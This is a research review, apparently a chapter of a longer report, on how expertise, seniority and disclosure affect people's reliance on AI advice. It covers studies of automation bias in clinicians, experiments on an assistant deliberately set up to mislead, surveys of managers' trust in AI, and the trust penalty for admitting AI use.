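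Experts may also check less in their normal jobs than they do in a study. One expert data scientist in the hiring test worked closely with the agent because the dataset was new to him. He said that in his daily work, he and his colleagues mostly look at summaries and no longer read the code or its output.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more work than they can handle, organizations rarely stop, and the reviewers keep approving work with little examination or by relying on signals such as the submitter's affiliation and reputation. The paper doesn't test this argument, but the argument fits the shortcuts that developers described. A heat pump specialist with five reports to read before lunch may, like the head of her department, look first at who sent them.

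## Does expertise protect people from relying on AI too much or too little?

Expertise does not always protect people from relying on AI too much. When researchers gave experienced doctors wrong advice, many of them followed it. Researchers often say that novices over-rely on AI and experts under-rely on it. There is evidence for both claims, but the experiments that found experts too sceptical mostly used good advice, while those that found novices too trusting mostly included some wrong advice.

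### Where the summary comes from

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. They all then received the same advice and could revise their estimates. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people.

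The researchers measured the weight people gave to advice by how far they moved towards it. A forecaster who starts at 40%, reads advice of 60% and settles on 45% has moved a quarter of the way, which is a weight of 0.25. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.30 that is typical in research on advice. With the algorithm's advice, the online participants made more accurate final forecasts than the professionals did.

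So the professionals had no special aversion to algorithms. They may also have ignored advice for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of world affairs. The main analysis pooled all four tasks, and Logg and colleagues expected the professionals to feel no more expert than anyone else about the man's weight or Tesla's sales. The professionals were also older, and 67 of the 70 were men.

The best-known evidence on how experts respond to wrong advice comes from radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

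When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% respectively. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. That group had only five radiologists, with more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

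The radiologists never rated the mammograms without an AI suggestion. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, and the very experienced radiologists may have done better on them simply because they were better at reading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to tools in use.

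### Knowing more and resisting more

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. Participants made diagnoses from 21 photographs of children's eardrums without help, then diagnosed all 21 again with suggestions from an invented AI system. The suggestions were right for 18 photographs and wrong for three. The table shows accuracy on those three.

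| Clinical experience | Without AI | With a wrong suggestion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | −16 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 |

The most experienced physicians were still the most accurate after seeing the wrong suggestions, but their accuracy had fallen at least as much as anyone else's. Most of their advantage came from already being better at diagnosing ear infections. They were also slightly better at keeping a correct answer. Ratios that Hedman and colleagues report imply that they abandoned about 47% of their correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong, compared with about 55% for the least experienced physicians. These figures are rough because they are based on only three photographs.

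The experienced physicians also showed little sign of ignoring good advice. When the suggestion was right, their accuracy rose 16 points, from 71% to 87%. The other groups gained between 14 and 17 points.

Very experienced doctors sometimes resist wrong AI advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each figure is based on just 30 readings.

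An even smaller study suggests that some clinicians may avoid being misled by AI because they pay little attention to it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians case notes and a tool that suggested whether a child had autism. Trainees were right in 69% of cases when the tool was right and in none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56% of cases when the tool was right and 67% when it was wrong. Only about half of the participants saw a wrong suggestion, and each of them saw just one, so the percentages could easily have come out differently. If the pattern is real, the tool neither misled the fully trained clinicians nor helped them.

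### Why lower trust is not better calibration

People who reject more advice will usually reject more wrong advice, even if they can't tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A trusting user accepts 90% of both kinds, and a sceptical user accepts 50% of both. A third user knows enough to check the recommendations, so she accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

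| User | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Sceptical | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Able to check | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |

The sceptical user accepts eight fewer wrong recommendations than the trusting user but rejects 32 more right ones. For both, 80% of the recommendations they accept are right, the same share they would get by choosing at random. For the user who can check the recommendations, the share is 90%. A researcher who counted only how often each person accepted advice would place her between the other two and miss that she is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

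Scepticism would be a better policy if the system were less accurate. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations were correct, the trusting user would make 26 appropriate decisions and the sceptical user would still make 50. Also, rejecting a correct recommendation does harm only if the person does something worse instead.

A change in trust can look like better judgment in real data too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw a more detailed breakdown and explanation of the AI's advice accepted 77.4% of correct advice, compared with 67.8% among those who saw only the overall recommendation. But they also overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). They made a higher share of appropriate decisions (66.9% against 61.8%) because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the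 time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, their share would have been lower (46% against 50%).

Hedman and colleagues' data suggest that participants weren't very good at telling right AI suggestions from wrong ones. Participants switched to the correct diagnosis 51% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and to an incorrect diagnosis 54% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. The 51% figure may be too low, because the counts behind it imply that participants were 78% accurate when the AI was right, while the paper reports 83% elsewhere.

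Specialists can be sceptical of AI and still tell its good advice from bad. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, but more on correct advice than incorrect. In the 2026 study itself, a small pilot mostly with nurses, participants said they trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. Gaube and colleagues found a similar gap between what radiologists said about AI-labelled advice and what they did with it.

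### When an AI system withholds some of its advice

Experts who ignore good advice might pay more attention to it if they got less advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 US adults recruited online. Participants rated how well three statements, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment," described them. The study classed the 115 highest scorers as experts and the other 340 as non-experts.

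Each participant made eight personal finance decisions. In one, a 30-year-old with $20,000 in a retirement account had to choose among five ways to invest it for 30 years. Every decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, usually read some advice, and then made a final choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

The researchers told 242 participants that the AI would offer advice only when it would be highly valuable. On two decisions between the third and the sixth, chosen at random, these participants saw the message "No advice available." The other 213 received advice every time. For the last two decisions, everyone received advice again, and the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. The researchers measured how often participants switched to it:

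| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Non-experts | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made the self-rated experts 15.1 percentage points more likely to follow it later and the non-experts 5.3 points less likely. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the non-experts' decline on its own was not.

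Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often experts accepted helpful advice. The researchers looked at decisions where an expert's first choice was poor and following the advice would have improved it. Before the two groups were treated differently, experts accepted the advice at similar rates, 61% in the group that would later have advice withheld and 57% in the other. Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41%.

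Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts get tired of reconciling the AI's advice with their own opinions. Each time the AI recommends something else, someone who already feels sure of her choice has to decide whether to trust it or herself, so less advice means fewer of these decisions. Someone who feels unsure struggles with the financial problem itself, and losing the advice doesn't make that easier.

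The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, experts rated the mental effort of dealing with the AI at an average of 2.64 when it always gave advice and 2.14 when it sometimes withheld advice. Non-experts averaged 2.81 in both groups.

But this burden seems to explain only a small part of the effect. The researchers estimate that the lower burden made experts 2.3 percentage points more likely to accept advice (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), out of a total difference of about 15. They still conclude that burden accounts for the effect, partly because almost no other effect remained in their model. But the model assumed that any other effect was the same for experts and non-experts. Since the two groups moved in opposite directions, their effects could have cancelled out. Participants also rated the burden after making their decisions, so those who had rejected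 the advice may have remembered it as more tiresome.

The experts may also have objected to what the advice said. In cases where one group received no advice, the AI recommended that the other group choose the second good option, even if their first choice was already good. Over the first six decisions, the AI disagreed with experts in this second group about three times on average, compared with once in the group that had some advice withheld. The researchers found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but this test was weak because only 55 experts received advice every time.

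All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether withholding advice would help experts reject bad advice. Withholding advice also hurt non-experts, who ended up with a good option 84% of the time on decisions three to six, compared with 93% for those who always had advice. A real system would presumably withhold the advice most likely to be wrong, which should reduce the harm.

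### Feeling expert and being expert

The self-rated experts in this experiment knew only slightly more than the non-experts, at least about these decisions. Across all eight, 73% of the experts' first choices were good, compared with 70% of the non-experts'. The experts were much more confident, at 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 52 for the non-experts. On the last two decisions, non-experts who had always received advice had the best results of any group, with 90% of their final choices good, compared with 78% for self-rated experts who had received the same advice.

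People can feel expert without knowing much about the question they are asked. The researchers recruited some participants because they had an active trading account. Someone who trades shares every week may reasonably say she can recognize a good investment, but she may know little about wills or credit cards, which the experiment also covered. Good results can also mislead people. Someone whose savings grew while the whole market was rising may credit her own judgment, and nothing would have corrected her.

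Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether actual accuracy could explain their result, and found no sign that withholding advice had a different effect on people who had made better choices early on. They conclude that people's belief in their own competence explains the result. This finding fits their conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because they measured competence with only two to six questions. They also expect professionals to react as the self-rated experts did, since professionals tend to be confident. But a professional's confidence may come from years of cases in which she learned whether she was right, and she might reject advice for better reasons.

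The difference matters for any study that lets people rate their own expertise, as Ma and colleagues did with the hiring test. Some self-rated experts may reject AI advice because they can see what is wrong with it, and others because they are sure of themselves. The first kind corresponds to the user in the table who can check, and the second to the sceptical user.

### Assistants that are always wrong

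Since experts notice more mistakes, an unreliable AI system should find it harder to mislead them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined how people respond to such systems in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a series of four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will have on day ten. (The answer is day nine, though many people say day five.)

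Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, it argued for the correct answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with great confidence.

Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Of these, 67% gave in to the assistant's wrong answer in the fifth conversation if it had been right in the previous four, and 21% did if it had been wrong in all four. Among participants who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which were not reliably different.

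Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and more often correct at the start, but they were no better at resisting the assistant (p = 0.40 across the three subjects), and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade.

This doesn't show that a physicist would be as easy to mislead about physics as anyone else. Most participants were undergraduates, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". Each step up the expertise scale was associated with only about two percentage points more accuracy, so self-rated expertise was a poor guide to knowledge here too. Unlike self-rated expertise, enjoying effortful thinking was associated with more resistance to being misled, but only by about four percentage points per standard deviation.

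Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to give in to the assistant, especially when that answer was correct. For correct first answers, the estimated chance of giving in fell from 82% among participants who were 50% confident to 60% among those who were 90% confident, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% for wrong first answers. But participants couldn't reliably tell from their confidence whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

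Even without feedback, participants often recognized that the assistant was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a correct answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Yet the participants who had resisted its false claims were no more suspicious of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. Similarly, a heat pump specialist who corrects an AI system's estimate of the market might still accept its next figure on a subject she knows less well.

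## Does seniority have the same effect as expertise?

People are called senior because they have authority over others' work or because they have long experience of doing the work, and the two seem to go with different attitudes to AI. In a 2026 survey, managers and executives were about twice as likely as other employees to trust AI over their own judgment. In two small studies, designers and software engineers with years of practice tended to question what AI produced or to limit what they asked it to do.

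### Trust in AI by rank

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees. In *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, Peck (2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives, who included vice presidents, owners and founders, said they trusted AI more than their own judgment. So did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers, but only 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors, who don't manage anyone.

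Managers gave this answer slightly more often than executives, although the headlines were about executives. The two-point difference is well within sampling error, since the 95% margin for the executives alone is about four points. The divide in this survey is therefore between people who manage others and people who don't, with no further rise in trust from managers to executives.

Executives also said they would believe AI before a well-informed colleague at more than double the rate of workers, according to Batchelder's *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (2026). International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) reports that they were 2.5 times as likely to trust AI output. Some of this difference may be general enthusiasm, since 85% of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organization, compared with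 56% of employees.

As Peck points out, Charter measured what executives say about their trust, not whether they follow AI's advice on important decisions. Charter also asked about AI itself rather than work that other people produce with it. An executive may trust a chatbot's answer to her own question but distrust a report that an employee made with the same chatbot, partly because of what she thinks of employees who use AI.

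The figures don't show that managers trust AI too much, either. The question compares AI with the respondent's own judgment, so the right answer depends on how good that judgment is. The department head in the heat pump example would probably guess the size of the Polish market less accurately than a current AI system would.

### Why managers might trust AI more

Managers may trust AI more because they use it more. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports how many of them used AI at least a few times a week where their employer provided it. The table shows these figures beside Charter's.

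| Role | Trust AI over own judgment (Charter) | Use AI frequently (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Executives or leaders | 32.8% | 67% |
| Managers | 34.8% | 52% |
| Individual contributors | 16.3% | 46% |

How often people use AI doesn't explain the pattern well. Managers were only six percentage points more likely than individual contributors to use AI frequently, but more than twice as likely to trust it over themselves. Leaders used it much more than managers did but didn't trust it any more. This comparison is rough because the two surveys may define the roles differently, and Charter left out people who don't use AI. Even a close match between use and trust wouldn't have shown that use creates trust, because trust may also lead to use.

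Another possible reason is that executives work further from the details. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, told Peck that AI is good at "giving you the executive summary" but less good at the specific problems that individual contributors face. He described technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly, without appreciating how much harder that is. In the heat pump report, an executive might read only that the market is growing fast, which could be true even though the market size counts many pumps twice.

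But a manager who runs a team of six is usually much closer to the details than a chief executive. If distance from the details were the main reason, executives would trust AI more than managers do, and in Charter's survey they didn't. Distance could still matter if most of its effect comes when people stop doing the work themselves.

People in senior roles may also learn of fewer AI errors. Suppose an AI system gets one answer in ten wrong. An analyst who learns the truth about 20 of its answers has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error. A director whose questions concern next year's demand or a possible merger might learn the truth about only three answers, which gives her a 27% chance. The two could form different opinions of the system even if they are equally good at recognizing errors.

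Experiments by Jones and colleagues support part of this argument. An assistant's earlier errors made participants harder to mislead only if the participants learned the correct answers. But nobody has measured how often executives discover that AI misled them.

Batchelder reports that 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. He also thinks many leaders feel pressure to have an answer for everything. He gives the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on it, although she has spent weeks on the work.

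These are Elliott's interpretations, and Charter's figures also fit other explanations. People who check more will find more to doubt, and executives often have to decide before anyone can resolve those doubts. The ratio also doesn't measure how common the behaviour is. It would be about 3.3 whether 10% of executives and 3% of workers did this or 66% and 20% did.

Age is probably not the main reason, because Elliott says the survey found sharper divides by career stage than by age. Batchelder also cites a Gallup survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29. Among those with jobs, 69% trusted work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. This gives little support to the idea that young people believe whatever AI produces. It doesn't show that young employees are more sceptical than their bosses, because the Gallup survey had no older group to compare them with.

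### When AI has a place on the organization chart

Charter's survey can't show how carefully managers check AI-assisted work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested this in an experiment with managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, 2026). They first surveyed 1,261 of them, of whom 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organization chart or on a chart of who does which work.

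About a week later, the researchers gave the same people 20 minutes to review five documents from their own field, all with planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents. The analysis covers the 813 people who completed the task and passed an attention check. Nearly two thirds of them were directors, vice presidents or executives.

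Everyone in the same field reviewed the same documents, but three groups read different descriptions of who had supposedly drafted them. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft them. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the organization chart. The third group read the same description of Alex, a human employee.

Across all 813 managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It seemed to affect only managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their org charts. The table shows how those managers' results changed when the label was "AI employee" instead of "AI tool".

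| Outcome | AI on the chart: with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label | No AI on the chart: with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points | 42% | +2 points |
| Requested another review | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Accountability assigned to self | 51% | −9 points | 62% | +1 point |
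| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

The review score, called F1, combines recall (the share of errors a manager caught) with precision (the share of her flags that marked real errors):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A manager who flags six passages and catches four of ten errors has a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.67 and a score of 0.50. Missing errors lowers the score, as does flagging correct passages. Wiles and colleagues write that the label reduced error-catching by 16%, which is a drop of 0.07 from a score of 0.44. Requests for another review rose 22 percentage points from 50%, a relative increase of 44%.

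More requests for review do not necessarily mean worse oversight. Almost everyone asked for another review when asking had no consequences, so the researchers gave managers who asked three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and took away three if they had caught more. Since these managers caught only 37% on average even with the "AI tool" label, asking was probably the right choice for most of them. In companies with AI on the chart, managers caught fewer errors with the "AI employee" label, but the label raised by about 17 points the share who correctly judged whether to ask for another review.

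The managers' answers about accountability suggest why they may have checked less carefully. A manager who drafts a budget with an AI tool is reviewing her own work, but if she receives the budget from an employee, she can see the mistakes as the employee's. An AI employee, however, can't be disciplined or lose a bonus. One manager said that if AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." An AI's name on an organization chart can therefore look like a signal of accountability even when no one is accountable for its work.

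The managers didn't treat ALEX-3 just like a human subordinate. In companies with AI on the org chart, managers gave slightly higher review scores and requested another review less often when the work was labeled as a human's rather than a tool's, though these estimates are uncertain. Compared with the tool label, the "AI employee" label lowered review scores and increased requests for another review.

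The result needs replication. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI on the chart, that is only about 190 managers, or about 60 per label. The evidence that the label's effect depends on the company is fairly strong for review requests (p ≈ 0.004, calculated from the reported standard errors), weaker for the review score (p ≈ 0.03) and weaker still for accountability (p between 0.06 and 0.08). The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers had only "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, so ALEX-3 may have seemed to have a better track record.

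Companies with AI on the chart were also larger, and their managers were keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, company size and being in the technology industry did not explain the pattern. They do not report a similar check for rank, which could explain some of the result, since 43% of respondents at companies with AI on the chart held the lowest of the three ranks, compared with 30% elsewhere.

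In the experiment, managers across all companies caught an average of only 41% of the errors under the "AI tool" label, which shows that high rank and work in the right field are not enough to ensure a thorough review. But all the participants had managerial duties, so the experiment can't show whether managers check AI-assisted work better or worse than their staff do.

### Designers and engineers with years of practice

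The evidence on experience in the work itself comes from much smaller studies. For *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) held two workshops with user experience (UX) designers, who plan how people interact with apps and websites. The first had 27 participants with 6 to 37 years of experience, and the second had 15 with less than three years. Both groups used AI tools to find problems in Netflix's mobile app and redesign it.

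The senior designers commonly worried about hallucinations (claims that AI invents) and questioned the data behind the answers. One asked, "GPT doesn't provide sources, so how can we verify this?" Some juniors found the answers persuasive and trusted them highly. Others also worried about hallucinations but found it cumbersome to check the answers separately.

The senior designers doubted the AI's answers, but many didn't know how to check them until they discovered tools that cited sources or searched the web for matching content. Their experience of design research had taught them that they needed evidence, but finding it required familiarity with AI tools, a different kind of expertise.

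Yoon and colleagues don't report how many juniors were in each camp, or whether either group accepted fewer wrong answers. The juniors' workshop was also 90 minutes shorter and took place after the researchers had decided to focus on trust, so the juniors may have discussed trust differently. The researchers first published the results in May 2024, and participants had used early tools such as Google's Bard. Designers who are now used to AI systems that cite sources may have different concerns.

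In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten junior and ten senior software engineers who use AI agents. The juniors had at most a year of full-time experience, and the seniors had at least five years, including one or more in an advanced role. Five seniors helped design a debugging task, which the juniors attempted with Cursor, an AI coding tool. The other five reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

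When they knew the work well, juniors and seniors both described giving the AI small, specific tasks and reading the result before accepting it. During the debugging task, one junior watched the agent make many irrelevant changes and stopped it, because the junior could see that the fix needed only three lines.

Seniors and juniors differed more on unfamiliar work. Seniors used AI to explore options or diagram the code. Some preferred narrow questions, such as which parts of the program run in which order, which left less room for a misleading answer. Juniors' reliance on AI went to both extremes. One trusted Cursor more than themselves in an unfamiliar program until colleagues had reviewed the work, and another compared coding with agents to "free-falling". Others rejected every suggestion, refused to read long lists of changes, or avoided AI and asked a colleague.

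A junior's suspicion could also be wrong. One objected when the agent disabled a component of the program, although the change was correct.

Using the agent may have made some juniors less sure of themselves. Their average rating of their ability to code without AI fell from 3.9 out of 5 before the task to 3.3 afterwards. All three who had given themselves the top score reduced it. The study had ten people and no comparison group, so the task could also have been hard enough to lower their confidence with or without AI.

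Only the juniors did the debugging task, so Feng and colleagues compared what juniors did in 30 minutes, and said about their jobs, with what seniors said about theirs. Seniors might also have relied on the agent if they had faced the same unfamiliar program and deadline. Several juniors said they would not have used AI if they had had much more time, and some who preferred to ask Cursor questions switched to letting it change the code.

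Neither study can establish how common these habits are. If three of ten juniors over-rely on an agent, the share among all juniors could plausibly be from 7% to 65%, even if the ten were a random sample. Feng and colleagues' sample was not random, since they recruited through LinkedIn and personal referrals. Such studies are more useful for identifying a behaviour and its possible causes. In Rahman and colleagues' much larger survey of 239 reviewers, years of experience did not predict distrust of AI-generated code, which is a reason to treat the smaller studies' findings with caution.

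### Different people with the same title

These findings can all be true, because the studies grouped people differently. A senior engineer with 15 years' experience and no staff would presumably be an individual contributor in Charter's survey, in the same group as a graduate in her first month. We can therefore learn little from Charter's comparison by rank about people with long practice in a craft. Yoon and colleagues' senior designers may also include managers, but in the workshop they did design work and judged the results.

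The subjects people decide about may matter more than their rank or years of service. In an invented example, everyone trusts AI over their own judgment on 10% of questions within their field and 50% of questions outside it. An analyst has 85% of her questions within her field, so she trusts AI over her own judgment on 16% of all her questions. Her director also decides about budgets, hiring, law and technology, and only 45% of his questions fall within his field. He therefore trusts AI over his own judgment on 32% of all his questions.

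These percentages are close to Charter's, even though the analyst and the director would react the same way to any given question. The numbers were chosen to produce this match, and Charter asked people for a general opinion rather than counting their decisions. But the example shows that a gap between ranks could arise even if rank has no effect on how people judge AI. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare managers and non-managers who know equally much about the work they are judging.

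The department head, who came from logistics, would give the same answer in Charter's survey for any of three reasons. If he trusts AI over himself on the heat pump market, he may be recognizing what he doesn't know. If he has managed people for so long that he now trusts AI over himself on delivery schedules too, he may be giving up a judgment that is still better than the AI's, or he may have noticed that his knowledge is out of date.

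## What does admitting AI use cost, and what does that do to disclosure?

A manager can trust AI's answers and still think less of an employee who uses it. In experiments with clinicians, supervisors and online workers, people rated someone lower when they knew that person had used AI, sometimes while calling the technology useful. This is a problem for anyone who relies on provenance, because often only the person who made the work knows what AI contributed. If admitting AI use lowers the reader's opinion of her, she has a reason not to disclose it.

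### Clinicians judging a colleague

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US hospital group, to rate a fictional doctor who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. One version didn't mention AI, another said the doctor had used generative AI in reaching the decision, and a third said the doctor had used it as an additional check. The recommendation was the same in every version.

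| Average rating | No AI mentioned | AI as a check | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Describing the AI as a check removed about half the penalty. The clinicians saw some value in the technology itself. They rated its usefulness for accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and gave 4.96 to a version customized for their own hospital group.

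Part of the penalty may be justified. If an AI system could have suggested the drug, a good recommendation is weaker evidence of the doctor's own skill. But this should lower the rating only to what clinicians would give a colleague they know nothing about, which is probably above 3.79. The skill score also averaged two ratings, one of them for the recommendation itself. If that rating had stayed the same, the other would have had to fall by more than four points, so the clinicians almost certainly rated the identical advice lower too.

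Yang and colleagues recorded how long the clinicians had practised. Seventy had five years' experience or less, and 50 had more than 25 years. The researchers used these figures to check that the three groups were alike, but they report no comparison between junior and senior raters, so the experiment can't show whether seniority made anyone harsher or more lenient. The 276 clinicians were also volunteers, out of about 4,000 invited in the summer of 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

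*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) gives a little evidence about age. In the study, 1,030 members of the public rated advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and the effect was stronger among younger participants. This doesn't support the idea that the oldest raters are the most suspicious, although age isn't the same as seniority and the participants were judging as patients.

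### Supervisors who never saw the work

In 2026 Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman published six studies in *The Leadership Quarterly* on how supervisors react to AI use. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 392 full-time managers played a game for real money. Workers had earlier produced a social media post and reported how many minutes they spent on it. Each manager learned whether detection software had classified a worker's post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarized, then chose whether to rely on the reported time or pay to check it.

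Managers had an estimated 68% chance of relying on the report if the worker had written the post, 24% if AI had written it, and 11% if the worker had copied it from someone else. The report was only a number of minutes, and the managers never saw the post, so they knew nothing about its quality. In *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Bigman as saying that employees who do better work with AI may still "lose their manager's trust simply because AI was involved". The game supports the claim about losing trust, but it can't show what happens when a manager sees that the work is better.

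The fall from 68% to 24% could have come from a modest difference in how honest managers thought AI users and non-users were. A manager earned $1.50 by relying on an honest report, nothing by relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 by checking, so relying paid more on average only if the chance of an honest report was above two thirds. A manager who believed that 70% of people who write their own posts are honest, and 60% of those who use AI, would rely on the first group and check the second. Managers did report less trust in AI users when asked directly, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for ratings of competence and professionalism.

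Software revealed the AI use in this game, which probably has a different effect from the worker admitting it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. People who disclosed AI use lost trust, but those whom someone else exposed lost more. The 24% may therefore overstate the effect of a voluntary admission.

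Avi Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, reports that the sixth study found the penalty outside games too, among academic advisers assessing real work by graduate students. He also reports that supervisors penalized AI use even when the organization allowed it, and that the penalty stopped being statistically significant only when the organization actively encouraged AI. Tangermann writes that the penalty persists even under encouragement. This conflicts with both fuller accounts, though a penalty too small for the researchers to detect may have remained.

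### Are evaluators who use AI more forgiving?

The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI judge other users less harshly. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did think so. In part of the research, employees who got help from AI were judged more harshly than those who got other kinds of help, so the penalty isn't just a dislike of people who need help.

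In an experiment reported in the 2024 poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, participants made hiring decisions for a reward that depended on choosing well. Evaluators who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate, which suggests that evaluators' familiarity with AI protects candidates from the penalty. But Meyers and colleagues found that supervisors who used AI also trusted AI-using employees less, and Schilke and Reimann found that a favourable view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly.

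The difference may come from what the evaluators had to decide. Someone who uses AI every day knows that a person can use it skilfully, which should help a job candidate. She also knows that a chatbot can write a social media post in seconds, so she has reason to doubt a worker who claims to have spent twenty minutes on one. No experiment has tested this explanation.

People may also judge others' AI use more harshly than their own. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* describes a study in which employees did this with their supervisors, even when the level of assistance was the same. Only 40% considered a manager sincere when AI had contributed heavily to an email, compared with 83% when it had contributed a little. So managers also have a reason to hide their AI use from their staff.

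These comparisons concern familiarity with AI, so they don't show whether people who know the subject of the work are more forgiving.

### What workers do when an evaluator is watching

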